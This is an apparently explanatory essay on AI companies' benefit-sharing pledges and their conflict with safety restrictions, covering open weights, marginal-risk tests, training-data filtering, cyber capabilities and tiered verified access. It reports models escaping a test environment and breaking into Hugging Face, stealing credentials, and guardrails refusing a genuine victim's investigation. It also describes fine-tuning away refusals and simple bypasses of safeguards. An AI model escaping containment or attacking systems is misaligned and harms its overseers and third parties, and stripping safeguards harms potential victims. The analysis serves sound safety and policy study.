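# Sharing the benefits of AI when safety calls for restricting it: weights, access, prices, profits and how to check them

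## What AI companies have promised, and why the promises conflict

A benefit-sharing pledge is a public promise by an AI developer that people beyond its owners and customers will gain from its technology. The leading developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have made such pledges, and they have also promised to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. Because both promises apply to the same models, a company that keeps one thoroughly will usually have to compromise on the other. For example, publishing a model is the simplest way to share it with everyone, but that includes criminals, and the simplest way to keep it from them is not to release it at all.

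The legal scholar Lévesque (2026) lists three company pledges in *Public Good or Private Gain?* Google DeepMind describes its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity; a fiduciary is legally obliged to put another's interests first. Anthropic has written "the long-term benefit of humanity" into its certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. None of these pledges specifies a price, a quantity or a date.

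### The wording, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI has written the most about its pledge, and changed it the most. It published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a young nonprofit. Its stated mission was to make sure that all of humanity benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". In the Charter OpenAI promises that if it gains a say in how the world uses AGI, it will work "for the benefit of all", and that it will avoid helping anyone to harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". So in 2018 OpenAI had already promised both to share AGI's benefits and to refuse some uses of it. The Charter leaves open whether everyone should be able to use AGI, or whether a few people may use it well on everyone's behalf.

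In 2018 OpenAI published most of its research, but it predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less and would make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important.

As a nonprofit, OpenAI also had to state its mission in its yearly US tax filings, and the statement got shorter over time. Fortune (2026) counted six changes in nine years of filings, and the last change removed every reference to safety. The software developer Willison (2026) compared the versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that only the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity had survived. OpenAI says its words and approach changed to serve the same goal. The company still talks about safety when it discusses its mission online, so the deletion is weak evidence of any change in conduct.

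In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), turned the Charter's ambiguous phrase into a promise of access. He wrote that power in the future will either be held by a small handful of companies or be decentralised and held by people, and that OpenAI wants to see "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He listed five principles. Democratization means resisting the concentration of power and having key decisions about AI made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone. Empowerment means giving users wide latitude. Universal prosperity depends on cheap computing and perhaps on new economic models that governments would have to consider. Resilience is society's ability to defend itself against AI's risks. Adaptability is OpenAI's freedom to revise its positions as it learns more.

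Six weeks later Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They named three goals for the company, which were to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". AI should be available to everyone, they wrote, "to use as much as they need". That promise is much bolder than anything in the Charter, and it is easier to check, because anyone with a free account can see whether they run into a limit.

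Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and the company's first listed value is to "Act for the global good". Willison (2026) found in the Delaware filings that the 2021 certificate ended slightly differently, with the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Neither version commits Anthropic to putting its technology in everyone's hands. It could therefore withhold a model from nearly everybody and consistently argue that it was keeping its promise, which OpenAI could not do so easily after April 2026.

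The drawback of this consistency is that nobody can say when Anthropic has fallen short. Anthropic says its legal form lets directors balance stockholders' interests with the public purpose. That permission sets no minimum for public benefit. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported experts' view that the filing leaves it wide leeway in how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

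### Model, use and money

A company can share three quite different things: the model itself, the use of it, and the money it earns.

A model is, in practice, a file of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. If the developer publishes that file for anyone to download, run and alter, the model has open weights. A developer shares less when it keeps the file and only lets people use the model, running it on its own servers and answering the requests they send. ChatGPT's free version works this way, and OpenAI (2026), in its public policy agenda, cites it as proof of a commitment to making the technology "freely and safely accessible". A company can also share money, either as profits or as shares in the company, including with people who have never used the model.

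Access, weights and money differ most in whether the company can take them back. A company can cut off a user at any time, but it cannot retrieve weights that strangers have copied. It cannot take back money either, but money does not help anyone break into a hospital's computers, as a model might. A cautious company can therefore give away money most safely, and it will guard the weights most closely.

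Anthropic shows how much the three can differ. At the end of November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), his main reasons were the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. Yet ABC News reports that Anthropic has promised a public benefit fund 5% or more of the company's stock, and that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The phrase "benefit of humanity" covers both keeping the model closed and giving away the money.

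### Why safety and distribution collide

The conflict starts with dual use, meaning that some capabilities can be used for both protection and attack. Altman gives two examples in the principles. Extremely capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. As models get better at cybersecurity, he also wants people to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

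The problem is clearest in software, where repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several of OpenAI's models escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 700 AI agents took part, running code on the platform's production servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Models that can find flaws to break into a system could presumably also find them for its owner.

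Companies use safeguards to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that label requests or answers as allowed or risky and can block them), and watch accounts for patterns of abuse. The classifiers and account monitoring run on the company's servers, so they don't apply when someone downloads open weights and runs the model on a private machine. That person can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. If the developer later discovers that it underestimated a capability, it can tighten the filters the same day on a model it hosts, but it can't recall downloaded copies.

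Even when a company keeps its model on a server, the text of a request often reveals little about the person who typed it. Suppose someone pastes in the code of a widely used program and asks the model to find a weakness and write a short demonstration that it is real. The program's maintainer would want this before writing a repair, and a criminal would want it before breaking in. The request doesn't show who the person is or whose system they will try the demonstration on, so refusing turns the maintainer away and answering helps the criminal.

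Even when a request's wording gives some clue, filtering blocks many legitimate requests for each attack it stops if attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 100,000 security requests come from attackers, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. It then stops 95 attackers and 1,998 legitimate requests, so fewer than one in twenty of the blocked requests is an attack. A looser filter would let many of those legitimate requests through, but also more attacks. No setting avoids both errors, so choosing one means deciding how much benefit to give up for how much safety.

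### The case against restriction

Restricting AI also has dangers, and the one OpenAI stresses is concentrated power. Altman and Pachocki argue that societies become fragile when a few people hold power, and "more resilient, adaptable, and free" when many share it. If they are right, a company that reserves its best capabilities for a few users loses some safety as well as some of the benefit, because whoever decides who may use a very capable model has power over everyone else.

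Their main comparison is electrification, which they credit with a substantial part of a gain of about 23 years in average lifespan by the end of the twentieth century. It is a good argument for spreading useful technology but has little bearing on dangerous capabilities, because electric light did not give households the means to attack their neighbours. Their other comparison, in a footnote, fits better and supports restriction. They write that cars became broadly beneficial because societies built systems around them, including traffic laws and drivers' licences, which restrict who may drive.

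The argument about defenders is stronger. Maintainers of open-source software, hospitals and water companies have to protect systems that attackers are already probing. If a company keeps a flaw-finding model from them and attackers obtain an equally capable one elsewhere, the restriction leaves defenders at a disadvantage. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, and its policy agenda calls for wider "trusted access" to AI-powered cyber defence tools. A restriction can also fail if other developers don't adopt it. Kreps suggests that competition from Chinese open models, which she thinks will probably tell users whatever they want, may lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their guardrails. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't protect anyone from accidents at the company that holds it. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, and keeping their abilities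 from customers did not prevent the break-in.

Commercial interest also favours restriction, because people must pay to use a model they can't download. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a company restricted a model for safety or for profit. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* argues that Altman offers people the use of AGI but says nothing about having many competing providers, which allows OpenAI to remain a central supplier while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. The criticism seems fair of the April text, since people who can only use a model depend on whoever runs it. In June Altman and Pachocki wished for a future in which many companies, communities and countries "can build, benefit, and hold power", but they did not commit OpenAI to publishing any model to that end.

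The weight these objections deserve depends on the capability. There is almost no case for restricting help with a medical bill. The case for restricting the design of new pathogens is very strong, because a single attacker could be enough to cause great harm, and the defence Altman proposes, countermeasures that work against any pathogen, does not require the public to have a model that can design one. Cybersecurity lies between the two because defenders need much the same skills as attackers.

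### How OpenAI wrote the conflict into its principles

Altman acknowledges the tension. Under empowerment he promises users broad latitude, but adds that minimising harm will mean caution while the evidence is uncertain and looser constraints as it accumulates. Under adaptability he goes further, saying he can imagine periods in which OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". That would mean giving users less for a while so that society has time to build its defences. He also concedes that caution can be mistaken, and calls OpenAI's past nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2 "a misplaced worry".

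The principles contain no rule for making this trade-off. Altman does not say who would declare such a period, what evidence would begin or end it, or which users would lose what. His only firm commitment is that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. Because of this exception, the company could justify almost any restriction or release under the principles.

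The newest statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), has a similar gap. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, give human empowerment as their reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting how far superintelligence may outstrip people. They propose that AI labs agree on capability thresholds and show, before passing each one, that they have sufficient safeguards. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

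OpenAI made a stronger commitment in its 2018 Charter. Worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise is the most striking part of the Charter that Altman leaves out of the principles. In the nearest passage, he foresees periods when OpenAI will work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before it proceeds further, but he does not commit it to step aside for a rival. He also leaves out the sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity and the promise to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

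OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, so the documents do not support the reading by Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, that the omission means OpenAI will no longer step aside. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, noted the day after the principles appeared that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, and the company has a legal reason to keep it there. When OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the new corporation would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

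Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI must adopt the Charter as its working principles, and in September 2026 it asked the company to confirm that it still stands by stop-and-assist and to describe its preparations. The condition itself requires less than that. It obliges the corporation to publish the Charter, which it characterises in passing, but does not fix the Charter's wording as of any date. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice of certain changes, but changes to the Charter are not on that list.

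Another condition is more directly relevant to the conflict. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This should keep profit out of decisions about whether to restrict a model. But it doesn't help the directors weigh wide access against protection from harm, because both are ways for AGI to benefit all of humanity.

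## Publishing model weights

Publishing a model's weights gives users more freedom than anything else a company can share, and leaves the company with the least control. Once other people have a copy, the company can no longer control who uses the model or for what. Arguments for and against publishing weights both start from this loss of control.

### What a developer publishes

The developer usually posts the weights on a public site such as Hugging Face, and users load them with free software. Most developers keep their training data and training code private, so outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls most of these models "open-weight" rather than "open source". Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, wrote it with Z.ai (also called Zhipu),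 a Chinese company that publishes some of the strongest open models. The framework covers the practical questions in detail, though Z.ai has an obvious interest in the answers.

Each download comes with a licence. The MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use, allows nearly any use, including commercial use. Z.ai chose it for a smaller model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, but wrote its own licence for its flagship, *GLM-5.3*. According to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the flagship's licence lets users run the model locally, retrain it and sell products built on it. Only companies with yearly revenue above $10 billion need a security review, and only if they want to offer the model to others as a service. Large cloud companies will probably respect that condition, but criminals have no reason to.

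A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary laptop. Most individuals who use a model of that size will therefore do so through a hosting company. Publishing the weights still gives them a choice of hosts, because no single company can reserve the model for itself.

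### What users gain

Companies adopt open weights mainly because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. Even the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, who were investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in July 2026, recognised in a letter that such models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. The letter is reproduced in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

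IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Both companies said they had paid the models' developers nothing.

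Airbnb's arrangement also has a privacy advantage, because a company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send customers' data to the developer. A hospital could keep patient records inside the building, and a clinic with a poor internet connection could run a small model offline. Users can also retrain an open model for a language or specialised trade that the large developers neglect.

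Independence from a model's supplier matters most when the supplier refuses a request. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, guardrails on American frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating the attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 instead. This is only one case, but it clearly shows safeguards denying help to a genuine victim.

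Some research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, requires the model's weights, which hosted services normally don't provide. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's statements about a model's safety, although they can't repeat the whole training without the training data.

All these gains go first to organisations with engineers and hardware. People without these benefit indirectly, through services that others build on the model. Open weights therefore have fewer direct users than a free chatbot, but give those users more power.

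### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot see how people use the model, as it could if it hosted the model itself. Tse and colleagues point out that it cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to anyone. It also loses a way to label what the model produces. A hosted service can put a hidden mark in its text or images to show that a machine made them, but someone running a private copy has no obligation to keep the mark.

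A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to block risky requests. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections Z.ai announced when it launched GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and skilled users can remove them and publish the altered copy for everybody else. Users can also weaken the refusals by accident while retraining the model for a harmless purpose.

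Finally, the developer can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but the fix reaches only those who install it. If many products are built on one open model, they all inherit its flaws, and some will keep the old version for years.

A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards, so a developer that wrongly publishes can never correct the mistake. Wrongly waiting is also a real loss, because people go without the model for some months and defenders may miss the chance to prevent some harm. Before publishing, a developer also has to consider what others could turn the model into, because people will keep improving the downloaded copies with tools that don't exist yet.

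OpenAI faced this choice in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write passable paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the smallest of four versions in February and worked up to the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. In April 2026 Altman called the worry misplaced, but he also credits the episode with teaching OpenAI "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each. He seems right that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced, but that is a poor guide to models that can break into computers. OpenAI could also correct its excess caution, because a company can still publish a model it has withheld.

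### Marginal risk

Developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights usually assess marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing models and tools. A rule against publishing any model that might help a criminal would forbid almost every release, since almost any capable model can give some help.

To apply the test, an evaluator picks a specific misuse, such as breaking into a company's network, and a type of person who might attempt it. The evaluator estimates how far that person could get with what is already public, including textbooks, search engines, hacking tools and existing models. The evaluator then estimates how far the same person could get with the new model, allowing for any changes skilled people could make to it. The difference is the marginal risk. A model that only repeats what is in every textbook has a marginal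 risk close to zero, however alarming its answers look.

How much a new open model adds depends heavily on what counts as already public. Other open models clearly do, but closed ones are harder to place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open model, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. GLM-5.2 could still have given criminals something new. In its later evaluation of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI switched off the safeguards of the American closed models to measure their full ability, and noted that the public versions have them on. An open model that only equals a closed one in such a test therefore offers criminals the same skill without the safeguards.

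Each release also raises the baseline for the next, which weakens the test whichever baseline is chosen at the time of release. Suppose that attackers using AI carry out 100 serious attacks a year, and that every developer follows a rule under which a release may add at most 5% to the current total. If each release adds the full 5%, the first brings the total to 105, the second to about 110, the tenth to about 163 and the twentieth to about 265. Attacks have then risen to more than two and a half times their original number, although every developer has followed the rule. If the developers had instead measured the total against the original 100 and agreed to stop at 120, the fourth release would have failed the test.

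Such a rule also favours companies that publish later. If one company publishes a dangerous capability and a rival matches it a month later, the rival adds hardly any new risk. One careless release can therefore make the rule easier to meet for every later developer. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated increases in risk call for a different threshold.

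But once someone else has crossed a fixed limit, a developer that still withholds its weights gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. Marginal risk is a sensible test for one company's decision, but it can't show whether the industry as a whole is taking too much risk.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The most thorough public use of the test came in August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by OpenAI staff, starts from a flaw in how developers had estimated the danger of open models. They had mostly counted how often the models refused harmful requests, which measures the model as released, but a determined attacker would alter it first.

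The researchers therefore simulated an attacker by training the larger of the two gpt-oss models further, removing its refusals and making it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They never released the altered versions.

They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" on its internal risk scale. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

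In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored three to five points above the DeepSeek model with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open models. But on most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, without browsing.

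The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints from the researchers. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. They write that these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The decision also took into account likely threats and the available safeguards.

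The study's errors run in both directions. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably understated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they used small training sets and simple tools, and a patient attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps of a real attack. For biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and was never public. They used it as an upper limit on what someone could extract from the public version by getting around its safeguards. That is defensible, but it may understate how much gpt-oss added.

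They also warned that a series of releases could bring open models to dangerous levels without any single step standing out, so they advised developers to consider the absolute risk too. They expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. They were reassuring about cybersecurity because every model was weak at it in August 2025, which was no longer true a year later.

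### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If people can remove a safeguard after release, a developer may do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, filtering some hazardous content out of the training data and roughly halving the text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found gpt-oss no worse at biology than they would have expected.

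O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered more severely and got a different result. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They compiled a list of terms associated with biological threats, and their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a gentler version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored many of them, so this version removed only 4.96% of documents in that phase. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

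The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

This is the most encouraging result so far on safeguards for open models, but it has limits. Although the filtered models lacked the knowledge, they could still use it when someone supplied it with the request, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the team tried, alone or together, withstood an attacker who combined methods.

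The models were also tiny by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters each, less than a hundredth of GLM-5.3's number. The team stopped training its unfiltered model once it answered half the questions correctly on a four-choice test of threat-related biology, where guessing would get a quarter right. So there wasn't much knowledge to keep out, and the study can't show whether a far larger model would work out the missing parts.

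The filter also makes the model less useful to some legitimate users, and tests on unrelated subjects can't detect this. A blocklist that includes words such as "pathogen" removes textbooks and research articles along with dangerous material, so the filtered model would presumably be less useful to a vaccine researcher than to a doctor's receptionist.

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues cited further studies and ranked filtering training data among the most durable defences available for open models. They report that it resists tampering far better than safeguards added after training, again with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. But researchers still don't know which training material produces which capability, or how to reliably identify what to remove at a larger scale, so the framework recommends filtering only alongside other measures.

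Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity. A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to handle a virus, but probably not without understanding why programs fail. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. According to Cornelißen's description of the model's documentation, its cyber capabilities then developed faster than Z.ai expected, with the largest gains in exploiting flaws rather than just finding them. To filter out that skill, a developer would probably have to remove much of what makes the model good at writing software.

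### Who publishes weights now

Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish most of the strongest open models. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 matched Kimi K3 for the top score among open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests of economically useful tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The best closed models remain somewhat ahead, with a lead of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute.

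Outside China, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December and, according to The Rundown AI, pitched it as an American alternative to the Chinese models. A few years earlier, most people would have named Meta's Llama models as that alternative. Eleven days before Ergo's release, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee found that the United States lacked open weights that could compete at the price and performance the market demands, a finding that also applies to Meta's models.

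The Chinese licences are becoming more restrictive. The committees found that some new ones require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has proposed export controls on AI technology. None of this affects copies already downloaded under the older terms, but a company relying on open weights can't be sure of getting the next version.

### The argument over a threshold

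Supporters consider open release the fairest way to distribute AI, because everyone receives the same file and nobody needs a company's permission. Tse and colleagues add that it spreads the capacity to develop and govern AI beyond "a small set of powerful countries and labs". This goes further than Altman's promise to put AI in as many hands as possible, since people using OpenAI's servers still depend on OpenAI.

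The fairness argument is strong for users, but it leaves out the people who may be harmed. A hospital that has never downloaded a model can still be attacked by someone who has, and nobody asked for its consent. Supporters reply that the hospital's defenders have the model too. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it wrote that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects. The scans benefit the public, but Z.ai could provide them without publishing any weights. Hugging Face's investigation is better evidence for publication, because the other suppliers had turned Hugging Face away.

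Those who favour a threshold would publish weights until models reach some dangerous level of capability. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers would publish green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. The limits would be lower for open models than for closed ones, because filters and account bans reduce some of the risk of a hosted model but can't do so for a downloaded one. The limit also depends on how well a society can defend itself, so a model might be acceptable only in countries that repair their software quickly. This makes sense, but it makes the threshold hard to state in advance, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open models.

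On 14 August 2026 Z.ai warned that its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. During that time, selected security partners would test the model in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, having acknowledged that it could not then control how people changed or used them.

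Earlier tests had given some reason to think the alarm excessive. In July the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 real software flaws, and it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so for an average of 20 flaws. Later tests of GLM-5.3 were much less reassuring. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of Anthropic's Claude models.

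They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so they have a stake in this conclusion. But outside tests support the finding on capability. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model to date. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

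The disagreement is largely about whether defenders gain more than attackers when a model's weights are published. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3. The case for a threshold is much stronger in biology, because a public model that can design pathogens would help defenders little more than a restricted one would. In cybersecurity, both sides have evidence, but neither has measured the net effect. A threshold also works only if the developers of the strongest open models adopt it, and most of them are in China.

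### The security argument in Congress

The two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, oppose reliance on Chinese models in particular. In their report, published on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation, they compare the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

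The comparison holds for the difficulty of switching. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. The comparison holds less well for control, because a company that already has the weights can keep running them whatever happens to the developer, and no one in Beijing can switch them off. According to IANS, the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American servers. But the chairmen also raise the possibility that training may have given a model behaviour that ordinary tests don't detect, and running the model in the United States doesn't protect against that.

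They also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy capabilities from American models, and describe cheap open weights as a deliberate state strategy to create dependence. In August, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

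*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations from the chairmen. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and require companies to list the AI components in their products. They would also have the United States build its own open-weight models. The committees present American open-weight models as a way to spare companies a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

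The chairmen therefore do not oppose publishing weights, which is hard to reconcile with their objection that Z.ai has made powerful cyber capabilities freely available in a model whose safeguards users can remove. An American open model with the same capabilities would address dependence on China and perhaps hidden behaviour, but criminals could download it and remove its safeguards just as easily.

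## Giving verified users more than the public

Tiered access gives verified users capabilities or looser safeguards that the public does not get. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can set different limits for each account, which is impossible with a model that anyone can download. If this works, a hospital's security team gets help that a stranger asking the same question does not. Tiered access should serve users like Hugging Face, because guardrails on American models blocked the company's investigation in July 2026.

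Companies have taken the idea furthest in cybersecurity. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now presents as Daybreak. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, a small group of chosen organisations, and has since built a wider Cyber Verification Program around it.

### From a blocked request to an approved account

By default, everyone's requests face the same trained refusals and classifiers, but most ordinary security work gets through. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that anyone can use the company's public models to review code, patch known flaws and look for weaknesses in their own source code. The classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit validation (proving that a flaw lets someone break in).

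OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example in which someone asks for a working exploit of a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary user, either a filter flags the chat and points to the application page, or GPT‑5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner that finds out-of-date versions.

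The blocked user can then apply for more access. Individuals prove their identity, while organisations describe their security work and name the account they will use.

If the company approves, it loosens some of the blocks on that account. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 then writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. A security team needs both to check that a repair works. GPT-5.5 still declines when the user asks for a test against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, writes a tool for that test and tries it on the practice server.

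That last request doesn't prove that the user owns the address, so OpenAI relies on what it learned about the user beforehand and on their promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable looser safeguards for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding tool, the user then has to switch on the looser setting, which is off by default. A team can therefore write ordinary software under the usual safeguards and loosen them only for security tests.

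Anthropic continues to monitor members after approving them. It requires them to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw any approval.

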